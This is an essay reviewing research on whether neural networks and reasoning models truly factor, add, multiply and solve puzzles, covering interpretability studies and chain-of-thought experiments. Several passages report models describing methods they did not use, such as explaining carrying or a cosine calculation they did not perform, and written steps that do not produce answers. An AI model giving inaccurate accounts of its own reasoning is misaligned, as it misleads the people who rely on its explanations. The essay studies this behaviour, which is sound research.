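
O'Donoghue and colleagues also used their networks to guide a search. The search fixes one bit at a time, starting with the largest and alternating between the two factors. Before each decision, the network makes five passes over the partial answer and estimates the probability that the next bit is 0 or 1. The search discards partial answers that can no longer give the right product, then keeps the most probable of the rest, up to a limit called the beam width.

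For 8051, several of these decisions follow from arithmetic alone. If the first bit of one factor were 0, that factor could be at most 63, and the largest possible product would be 63 × 127 = 8001, which is too small. Both factors must therefore begin with 1. The first choice left to the network is the second bit of the first factor. If it selects 1, that factor is at least 96, and the second bit of the other factor must be 0, because 96 × 96 = 9216, which is too large.

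A wide enough beam makes the network unnecessary. For 8051, at most 64 partial answers can remain at any stage, so a beam of 128, one of the widths in the study, keeps them all and would reach 83 × 97 even if the network's probabilities were random.

Numbers with factors of up to 16 bits are a better test. By a rough count, 25,000 partial answers typically survive at the widest stage, and the widest beam in the study holds 1,024. Keeping 1,024 at random would find the factors roughly one time in ten. The search factored about 15.5% of the test numbers with a network trained for only 2,500 steps. The network helped, but much of the success probably came from discarding impossible products. For 28-bit factors, where the networks had learned only copying and local arithmetic, the search found no factors at any beam width.

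### One success at 68 bits

The study's main result is that it factored 68-bit integers, while the previous learned system reached 56 bits. For this test, O'Donoghue and colleagues used the 12-billion-parameter network without beam search and took one guess for each of 15,523 semiprimes of exactly 68 bits. They then applied Coppersmith's algorithm, which can quickly recover the rest of a prime factor if at least the leading half of its bits are known. Here it needed the first 18 of 34 bits.

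The network succeeded once, on 182,990,651,592,147,505,079, which is 15,850,613,929 × 11,544,704,351. Its guess matched the first 19 bits of the smaller factor, and Coppersmith's algorithm found the rest. Trial division could have found them too, since 16 unknown bits leave only 32,768 odd candidates.

The factors are correct, but the result is almost no evidence of a capacity to factor 68-bit numbers. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the network with a rule that involves no learning, which picks the larger factor at random from the range where it could lie and divides to get the other. Over 15,523 numbers, this rule would produce 0.62 successes on average and have a nearly even chance of at least one.

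The network did learn something about the leading bits. It matched the first ten bits of a factor for 189 numbers, compared with about 152 for the random rule and about 61 for guessing each bit separately. Most of its advantage over guessing bit by bit therefore came from the constraint that the two factors must multiply to roughly the right size. After the fourth bit, each additional bit roughly halved the number of matches, as a coin toss would.

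Even a rare success can matter to a key's owner, but blind guessing does almost as well at this key size, and both become hopeless for longer keys.

### New semiprimes made from familiar primes

O'Donoghue and colleagues kept every test semiprime out of the training data, but its two prime factors still appeared there in other semiprimes. The 3,512 primes below 2¹⁵ have about 6.17 million products. The researchers held back 2,048 of these and trained the network on the rest. Each remaining product appeared about 266 times during training, and each prime appeared more than 900,000 times.

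The test therefore requires the network to fill in missing lines of an almost complete table. A stored table can't do this, because it has no entry for the missing number and the entries on either side have unrelated factors. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that their setup rules out direct memorisation, though they accept that the network benefits from training on the same primes. It might have memorised the primes and learned to recognise multiples of each. That would resemble trial division with a fixed list of primes, which is a real method but fails for any prime not on the list.

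In the earlier study, *Discrete Denoising Diffusion Approach to Integer Factorization*, Freivalds, Ozoliņš and Bārzdiņš (2023) used a stricter test. They trained a much smaller network on products of random odd numbers and tested it only on numbers whose prime factors had not served as factors in training. The network factored 98% of 32-bit numbers within 8,192 steps and 31% of 40-bit numbers within 16,384, so recognising familiar primes can't fully explain its success.

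But Freivalds and colleagues checked the network's guess at every step by multiplying, and stopped when one was right, so the network had thousands of attempts at each number. For the 32-bit numbers, dividing by all 6,541 odd primes below 65,536 would take fewer steps and always work. For the 40-bit numbers, trying 16,384 different odd 20-bit numbers at random would succeed about 12% of the time, so the network did better than random guessing. Trying 16,384 different 20-bit primes would succeed about 67% of the time, which is better than the network did.

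The network's mistakes also suggest that it was matching the bits of the product and not testing for divisibility. When Freivalds and colleagues gave it 3,776,028,761, which is 59,393 × 63,577, it answered 59,229 × 63,789. That product is less than 0.06% too large and differs from the target in only four of 32 bits, but both wrong factors are divisible by 3 and the target isn't. Nearly all the failures were near misses of this kind.

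O'Donoghue and colleagues found that each extra bit in the factors roughly doubled the training their network needed to reach the same average error. If that trend continued, going from 15-bit factors to the 1,024-bit factors of a typical modern key would take more than 10³⁰³ times as much training. They describe the network as carrying out "a kind of learned brute force search".

This describes the growth reasonably well, since trial division also takes about twice as long for each extra bit in the factor. It is less certain that it describes what happens inside the network, because the doubling measures how hard the network is to train, and a good method could also be hard to learn.

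### A network that may have read only the size of the number

Another attempt at learned factoring shows how a network can do better than chance on new numbers without learning anything about their factors. In *Integer Factorisation, Fermat & Machine Learning on a Classical Computer*, Blake (2023) trained a small network to judge whether one prime factor of a 426-bit semiprime was between two and three times the other. This was true of half the numbers, and the network judged 72% of unseen numbers correctly. Enough reliable judgments of this kind could narrow down the ratio of the primes until an extension of Fermat's method found them.

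Blake had expected no better than a coin toss. Unable to explain the result, Blake said a coding error or an accidental bias in the data might have caused it and asked others to repeat the experiment.

The published code contains such a bias. It chooses the ratio first, picks one prime from a range that depends on the ratio, and discards products that don't have exactly 426 bits. As a result, the "yes" numbers are all smaller than three quarters of 2⁴²⁶, while many of the "no" numbers are larger. A rule that answers "yes" for numbers below about 0.66 × 2⁴²⁶ and "no" for the rest would be right about 72% of the time.

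The network had therefore probably learned how the program generated its semiprimes. It was like the tipped-off system, except that nobody had meant to give it a tip. Testing it on new numbers did not rule this out, because the same program had generated them.

### Adding 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. Anthropic trained the model on text and did not give it a procedure for arithmetic. When researchers at the company looked inside the model as it added 36 and 59, they found that one path through the network estimated the size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. They did not find a memorised table of sums or the column addition that children learn at school.

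The combination works because one path gives the sum's approximate size and the other gives its last digit. Suppose the first path puts the sum somewhere from 88 to 97. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, the sum must be 95, the only number in that range ending in 5.

When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. The explanation, though not the addition itself, is a pretence in this report's sense, because it describes steps that the researchers did not find. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's own account of its method.

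People who judge a capacity by its method can still accept this method, because combining an estimate with a last digit works for many sums the model has never seen, and Millière and Rathkopf warn against insisting on human methods. A follower of Searle would not be persuaded, since nothing in the two paths shows that the model knows what 95 is.

The model sometimes explains an answer without having a working method. When researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation and gave an answer, but Anthropic reports "no evidence at all" that it had done the calculation.

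### Clocks and logarithms

The classic example of a learned method is from 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did modular addition. This is addition on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2 if the clock has 12 hours. As *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) summarises the result, the network represents numbers by a few waves and combines them using trigonometry. In effect, it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. With w as the rate at which the angle grows, one of the identities that make this possible is

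$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Networks like this one often memorise their training examples first and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly, which is called grokking. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) describes this as a move from memorisation to "genuine algorithmic understanding". "Understanding" may be too strong, but the change matters for the view that a system's method decides whether it solves the problem. The same network can behave like a stored table early in training and like a program later, and its score on the training examples would be perfect both times.

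Researchers found it harder to understand how networks had learned to do modular multiplication, or multiplication on a clock. The internal signals seemed to involve waves of every possible frequency, so they suspected a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows that researchers had been using the wrong mathematical description. The network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition.

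Multiplication modulo 7 can be done by adding positions in a list. The powers of 3, divided by 7, leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then repeat. In this list, 6 is third and 4 is fourth, so their product is at position 3 + 4 = 7. The list repeats after six entries, so the seventh entry is the same as the first, which is 3. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 6 times 4 is 24, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

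The network in the study did arithmetic modulo 113. It was trained on 30% of the possible pairs and had to generalise to the rest. An observer who hadn't yet found the right description of its method might have mistaken it for a collection of shortcuts. Failing to find an algorithm in a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

### Learning to carry

In long multiplication, a carry may depend on many earlier digits. For 83 × 97, the first column is 3 × 7 = 21, which gives the digit 1 and a carry of 2. The next is 8 × 7 + 3 × 9 + 2 = 85, which gives 5 and a carry of 8. The last is 8 × 9 + 8 = 80, which completes 8051.

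In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues looked inside several language models and found what they called a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that each respond to a certain range of inputs. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, summarise that work as finding no part of the network dedicated to carrying. Such a model could be weakly equivalent to a pupil doing long multiplication, giving the same answers over some range by a different process.

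Other networks do learn to carry. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two small transformers of the same design to multiply four-digit numbers. The one trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% of the products right. The other was given worked steps at first, which the researchers removed a few at a time until it had to do the whole calculation internally, and it got every test product right.

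The first layer of the successful network multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results, and the second layer collects the results used in each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues could also read the running total of each column, including the carry, from the network's internal state with a linear formula. They could do this much less accurately in the network that failed.

A linear formula is too weak to do the multiplication itself, so using one to read the total meets Aaronson's condition that the translation must not solve the problem. This answers the possible objection that the total is there only because researchers choose to read it that way.

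The failed network still got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the first digit of the product and the last three, but never mastered the four in between. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also found that transformers learn the digits of a product partly independently. As with the bits of 83 and 97, a system can get most of the pieces right and have almost no ability to get the whole answer right.

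Bai and colleagues got the same design to multiply with 99% accuracy, without worked steps, by training it to predict the running total as well as the answer. A larger network with ordinary training still failed. The original low score was therefore evidence about the training and did not show that transformers of this kind can't learn multiplication.

### Is the carry used?

Finding a carry inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Yetman compares this with a map of Toronto, which contains information about the city's streets even if its owner uses it only to soak up spilled milk. To find out whether a system uses some internal information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the system's behaviour changes as they would expect from the information's supposed meaning.

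Satariyan and colleagues found that putting a space between the digits raised a small transformer's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 1% to 89%, perhaps because each space gave the network a separate place to prepare the next digit. They also found that just before certain digits of the answer, the network's internal states lay on a ring, with the angle indicating the carry.

They then copied the state at one of these spaces into another problem, usually one with the same column total but a different carry. For one of the middle columns, the network changed its digit to match the copied carry in up to 84% of cases. Almost all of the remaining errors were off by one, as would be expected from occasional small errors in reading the dial.

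This experiment directly tests one of the causal links that Chalmers required, so it provides the kind of evidence needed under the view of simulation as computation. But it can't distinguish the carry from the column total that includes it, because the researchers held the rest of the total fixed. It also doesn't show how the network computes the carry.

### Changing a step the model has written down

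Testers can also change a line that a language model has written. For 83 × 97, a model might write the partial products 581 and 7470 and add them to get 8051. If a tester changes 581 to 584, a model that uses its written numbers should answer 8054.

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used changes like this to train a detector that predicts from a model's internal state whether the sum depends on the written products. They applied it to two-digit multiplication by three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. In 23.6% of cases for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 15.8% for Google's Gemma 2, the written products added up to the stated answer but didn't appear to produce it.

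Meta's Llama 3.1 more often used the method it wrote out but made mistakes, whereas the other two models sometimes wrote out a method they didn't use. In 26.2% of cases, Llama's answer did depend on the written products, but it added them incorrectly. A tester who marked only the answers would rank Llama below the other two.

Hong and colleagues interpret an answer that doesn't depend on the written products as direct recall. That goes a little too far, because a model might also identify the altered line and redo the multiplication. They also trained the models further, rewarding agreement between the written steps and the detected process. In multiplication, the models then began to follow the steps they wrote, which they had previously followed only in part.

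### What tracing can't yet show

The clearest results come from small networks trained on a single task. For large models, Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that understanding the result takes a person several hours. *Circuit Tracing* describes tracing steps in a "replacement model", which replaces parts of the original with more readable components trained to approximate them. If the replacement model reaches the right output in a different way, the trace may describe a method that the original doesn't use.

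Repeating a trace with other tools is one check on this. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* retraced how GPT-2, an early language model, judges whether one number is greater than another. It recovered interesting structure but found some differences from an earlier account of the mechanism.

Another way to check a tracing tool would be to use it on a network whose method is already known. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes transformers with weights programmed to carry out readable procedures. In the one for multiplication, the first layer multiplies one number by each digit of the other, much as in long multiplication. If a tool couldn't recover this procedure, there would be little reason to trust its results on a network whose method is unknown.

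Even a perfect trace of the network's computation would leave part of the dispute unresolved. Finding a carry in the network doesn't satisfy someone who thinks that symbols need a conscious interpreter to have meaning. Nor does it answer Kripke's sceptic, who can ask why the mechanism counts as multiplication when a network built for four-digit numbers gives no correct answer for five-digit ones. The trace does help predict which new problems the network will get right.

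That question is still open for factoring networks. O'Donoghue and colleagues infer "learned brute force" from success rates and how much training the networks needed, but no one has traced the mechanism. Researchers could test whether the group's 15-bit network recognises multiples of familiar primes by excluding some primes from training entirely and checking whether it still finds them. They could also look inside the network for a signal that a particular prime divides the input, switch it on for a number that the prime doesn't divide, and check whether the network then gives that prime as a factor.

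## Correct answers from reasoning models, and problems with no known answer

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong. A teacher who saw only the answer to 16/64 would not find out that the pupil's method was faulty.

People who judge a system by its output object to the trick only because it fails on other fractions, while those who judge by method object to it even for 16/64. Much of this argument is now about reasoning models, language models trained to write out a series of steps before they answer. The steps look like the model's reasons, and a tester can read them without examining the network.

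### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple maths and logic when the prompt contained worked examples, or just told them to "think step by step". The text a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. This text becomes part of the model's input, so a line like "8051 divided by 7 leaves 1" can affect what the model writes next. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model trained to produce a chain of thought automatically.

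*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2026) describes how this training works, using DeepSeek R1 as an example. The model writes many chains of thought for each practice problem, all ending in an answer. A separate program checks the answers, and the training adjusts the model to make chains with correct answers more likely.

The program doesn't check the steps. If the problem is to factor 8051, a chain with 22 correct divisions and a chain with 22 wrong ones earn the same reward, as long as both end in 83 and 97. Correct steps may still become more common if they tend to lead to correct answers.

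### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a much-discussed critique of reasoning models. They used four puzzles of adjustable size, partly to avoid benchmark contamination. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a stopover. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

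The researchers gave each model 25 tries at each size and checked every move with a simulator. The reasoning models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but the models began to fail at 7 or 8, and with more disks their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit.

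Two other results were more surprising. The models did no better when the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle and they only had to carry it out. And Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about 4 in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people who can't all be left together. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models may have seen few in training.

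The psychologist Gary Marcus welcomed the paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, and pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. But he conceded that many people make mistakes with 8 disks. If failing at 8 disks proved that a solver could not reason, it would prove that those people could not reason either.

*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, identifies a pattern that the Apple paper shares with earlier critiques. The critics grant that language models do impressive things, show that the models fail on some simple problem, and conclude that the impressive results are an illusion based on memorised examples or rules of thumb. The conclusion is weak because a solver can know a method and still make mistakes when applying it.

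### Were the puzzles fair?

Within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the River Crossing puzzles with 6 or more pairs of people and a boat that holds 3 had no solution. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. Apple later dropped those cases, but replied that the models mostly failed from 3 pairs upwards anyway, even though the puzzle with 3 pairs takes only 11 trips to solve.

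Lawsen also argued that the models stopped early in the Tower of Hanoi because the list of moves was getting too long, but this doesn't fully explain their failures. One model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But by Lawsen's corrected estimate of 10 tokens (short pieces of text) per move, the full solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and Apple allowed 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues add that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. A model that was only saving space would leave a correct but unfinished list.

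In the other experiment, Lawsen asked the models to write a short computer program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did this very well, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Apple's researchers were unimpressed, since programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common and the models had probably seen them in training.

Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, dismissed the comment as an error-ridden joke. The comment did contain errors, but its point about River Crossing is correct regardless of who wrote it or why, and anyone can check it.

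*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model still struggled at around 8 disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time to rule out length as the problem. In River Crossing, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for 4, but often failed with 5 pairs and a boat for 3. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can shuttle all the others across in 197 trips of the same kind. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, just as 8049 is easier to factor than 8051 by trial division but much harder by Fermat's method.

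### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Shojaee and colleagues didn't let the models use tools, and they cite the Chinese room to argue that someone can use tools well without understanding the problem. But the example undermines their argument, because Searle's occupant follows long lists of rules perfectly by hand and still understands nothing. If the Chinese room is a good argument, a model that made all 255 moves correctly would not have shown understanding either. Apple's puzzles test whether a model can carry out a procedure reliably, which is worth knowing but is a different question from whether it understands the problem.

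Long procedures also punish small error rates severely. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of finishing n disks in the fewest possible moves is

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

If the probability of getting each move right is p = 0.99, the chance of making every move correctly is 73% for 5 disks, 8% for 8 disks and about one in 29,000 for 10. A clerk who knew the method perfectly but made a mistake on one move in a hundred, on average, would appear to collapse in much the same way as the models.

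A constant rate of slips can't be the whole explanation, because it would not depend on the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

If most of the errors come from carrying out the steps, breaking the task into smaller pieces should help, and it does. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system prompts a model for each move separately, several times, and chooses the answer that wins the vote by a clear margin.

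Voting works only if the model is usually right. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of checkers swap places. They gave the models the solution strategy and asked for one move at a time. Most moves were easy, but on a few of them OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. The hard moves differed between models. Pushkin and Abbé also had o4-mini work out several moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. With this change, it solved the puzzle with 13 checkers on each side in 76% of runs, where voting alone had failed.

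On Harding and Sharadin's definition, these results are evidence that the system has the capability, since one favourable set of conditions is enough. But the software around the model splits up the task, counts the votes and keeps track of the position, so the system that can solve the 20-disk puzzle is the model and the software together.

### Tests of newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, without tools, on nine kinds of puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Google's Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. Success still fell as the puzzles got harder, most steeply in the middle of the difficulty range, and no model got past the easiest level of sudoku.

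Utsho and colleagues assume that a model using a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so they treat a sudden drop as a sign of pattern matching. The clerk who slips once in a hundred moves is a counterexample, and they use the same formula for the chance of success themselves. The rules of their checkers puzzle allow a checker to jump only over one of the other colour, but their published verification program accepts a jump over either colour, so it may have passed some wrong solutions. Wrong answers are much less likely to pass when the check is one multiplication.

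Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, and that it would be interesting to repeat the tests. Utsho and colleagues' study can't settle whether he is right about newer models, because all six of the models it tested are older than GPT-5.5. Bubeck may well be right that newer models can solve larger puzzles, but that wouldn't show whether the steps they write are the reasons for their answers.

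### Training a model on the wrong steps

In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether the content of the steps matters at all. The group trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. They used mazes because a standard search algorithm, A*, can solve them and record every square it considers. A program can then check each step that a model writes, which is rarely possible with steps in ordinary English.

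They trained one model on 500,000 mazes with only the solutions, and another on the same mazes with the correct A* record before each solution. For a third model they shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the search record of an unrelated maze but still had its own correct solution. They then tested all three on 1,000 new mazes of the same type and 1,000 of an unfamiliar, cave-like type:

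| Training data | Familiar type solved | Cave-like type solved | Correct steps, where a familiar maze was solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% | No steps written |
| Correct records | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Shuffled records | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

The model trained on shuffled records did slightly better than the one trained on correct records, and about eight times as well as the one trained only on solutions. Further training that rewarded correct solutions widened the gap between the first two models. On the familiar type of problem, the model trained on shuffled records then scored 99.5%, and the one trained on correct records scored 89.6%.

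The equivalent in factoring would be a model that, when asked to factor 8051, writes out a search for the factors of 8633 and then correctly answers 83 and 97. Anyone reading its steps would conclude that it couldn't factor numbers. But the maze model solved five out of six new mazes, and since it can't have stored those answers, some process inside the network must have found the paths. The experiment shows that the written steps don't describe this process, but it doesn't show what the process is.

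The extra text may simply give the network more computation before it has to answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the extra text makes it easier for the model to fit the correct solutions.

These were small models trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they further trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, but nobody outside the companies that build the largest models can run this experiment on them.

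According to Quanta Magazine, a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in the chains of thought of leading open reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to maths questions. Cutting half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the mazes, because a step can be useful without changing the answer. For example, it is sensible to multiply 83 by 97 to check a factorization, even if the answer stays the same.

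Richardson and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is at best a partial and unreliable record of how the model got its answer. The model that added 36 and 59, for example, described carrying the 1 but had computed the sum another way. Someone who judges by method therefore can't use the chain of thought alone to decide whether a capacity is genuine.

### Shortcuts and Potemkin understanding

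A model can also give the right answer but state the wrong rule. In 2025 Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tested reasoning models on visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. They also asked the models to state the rule. When the grids were given as text, the best models got about as many answers right as people did, but were much more likely than people to rely on what the researchers called "surface-level shortcuts", such as rules about the numbers that stood for the colours.

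When the models had to work from images, their scores fell sharply, but they often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Grading only the answers therefore overestimated the models' ability on text and underestimated it on images.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes similar failures in more recent models, which have since been replaced. The models played unfamiliar games without instructions. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a confident but wrong theory of the game. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to turn it into a plan. In one game, it correctly identified a mirror effect, then considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Tower of Hanoi.

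Also in 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues gave the name "Potemkin understanding" to cases in which a model explains a concept correctly but then makes mistakes in using it that no person who understood the explanation would make. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. Seven models, tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, gave correct definitions about 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example.

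Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams written for people may be a bad test of what a model can do. A few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. A pupil who can explain what a prime is and why trial division stops at the square root can almost certainly factor 91, but a model might give the same explanation and then call 91 a prime, although it is 7 × 13.

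For factoring, the remedy is to ask for factors instead of explanations. A remedy is harder to find for a subject like game theory, where testers often use explanations to judge whether someone understands.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. This hypothesis would explain both the odd steps and the good answers. On this account, a model has absorbed an enormous number of worked solutions, and its chain of thought makes a suitable one easier to recall. He compares this to mumbling to help yourself remember something, where it hardly matters what you mumble if it works.

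The hypothesis fits the maze results fairly well. It would also explain why reasoning models have improved so much in maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training can reward the right ones. Kambhampati thinks Apple's researchers found the limit on how many steps the models had learned to imitate, and that newer models have raised this limit, usually without learning the algorithm.

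But "retrieval" can mean recalling an answer or recalling a method. Nobody can recall the factors of a new 270-digit semiprime. A model might recall trial division from a textbook and apply it to 8051, and it would then be factoring, just as a pupil who learned the method at school would be. The hypothesis counts against a genuine capacity only if the model combines pieces of old solutions without following a general method. Testers would expect such a model to fail on problems unlike any it had seen.

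Kambhampati does not consider the matter settled and says he wants to know what the models can and can't do. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what they can do than why they can do it.

### Unsolved problems that had been solved

Open problems in mathematics seem to be an ideal test of this, because there is no known answer to recall, but it isn't always easy to tell which problems are open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site marked a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he hadn't seen. Weil deleted the post.

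Finding those papers was useful, and some would have been hard to find by keyword search. But the system was passing on solutions that other people had worked out. A tester who has just multiplied two random primes knows that the product is a new instance. New research problems are harder to make, and a mathematician who calls a problem open is relying on a literature search that may have missed a solution.

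### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. For seven points the maximum is 12 pairs, which you get from the corners and centre of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1. The hard part is finding how this maximum grows as n gets very large.

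Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model had reasoned "like a human would", without proof-checking software, and that anyone could read its chain of thought. But OpenAI had published only a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. Like Google DeepMind and Anthropic, OpenAI keeps the raw chains of thought private. Mathematicians can check the proof but not whether the chain of thought led to it.

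This result rules out a stored table, because nobody had an answer to store. It also rules out blind luck, since a random string of symbols has practically no chance of being a correct proof of any interesting theorem. And it refutes the claim that a system trained on human writing can't do anything the writers couldn't, a claim Yudkowsky attacked with his list of semiprimes.

The model that solved this problem, open since 1946, may have done so by recombination, taking techniques from many papers and putting them together in a new way. Kambhampati uses the phrase "stitching together" for what he thinks reasoning models do. Human mathematicians work like this too. The number field sieve combines Fermat's difference of squares with number systems that other people had invented for other purposes, and nobody says that its inventors only appeared to solve a problem. If recombination can solve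 a problem that had been open for so long, it is hard to justify calling it "mere" recombination.

Understanding is a separate matter, because Searle's argument applies to a difficult theorem exactly as it does to two plus two.

The unit distance proof shows that such a system can do what no mathematician had done, but it is only one success. To know how reliable the system is at research, we would also need to know how many other problems it tried and how often it failed.

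In December 2025, some months before this proof, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested a way to describe such success. Tao has worked with Google DeepMind on using AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. He doubted that current tools were close to true general intelligence, but thought "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. By this he meant the ability to solve broad classes of hard problems by somewhat ad hoc means, which might include brute force, chance, or tricks from the training data. He added that people tend to be both clever and intelligent, whereas AI can have one without the other. He compared the effect to a magic trick, which is less amazing once you know how it works.

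Tao's distinction depends on how a system solves problems, not on how hard they are, so the later proof doesn't refute it. The proof does show that cleverness in this sense can solve much harder problems than many people expected. It is also unclear how anyone would tell cleverness from intelligence in a system whose chain of thought is private and possibly unrelated to its answer.

### When nobody can check the answer

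Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that how much this matters depends on the task. Her example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody knows exactly what associations it relies on, but its predictions seem to work, and biologists use them. Someone who wants the factors of a number can take the same attitude, because one multiplication is enough to check the answer, and a correct answer is still correct even if the reasoning behind it was bad.

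Most questions don't have a check like this. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on new X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but less well on X-rays from elsewhere. They found that it could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others. The network could therefore get many answers right partly by recognising the hospital. A doctor who saw only its answer for a single X-ray could not have noticed this.

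Mitchell thinks the reasons behind an answer matter most when a problem has no known answer. She told Quanta Magazine that people need "the right answer for the right reason" to trust these systems, and she meant this to apply beyond maths and programming. The right reason makes it likely that the next answer will be right too, and if nobody can check that answer, there may be little else to go on.

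Factoring is a poor guide to such cases because a tester can generate as many new semiprimes as necessary and mark every answer with certainty, without looking at the method. Someone who asks an AI system whether a patient needs an operation, or whether a new policy will reduce crime, can't check the answer this way before acting on it. They can ask for an explanation, but as the maze experiment showed, a model can write a long and orderly search unrelated to how it found the answer.
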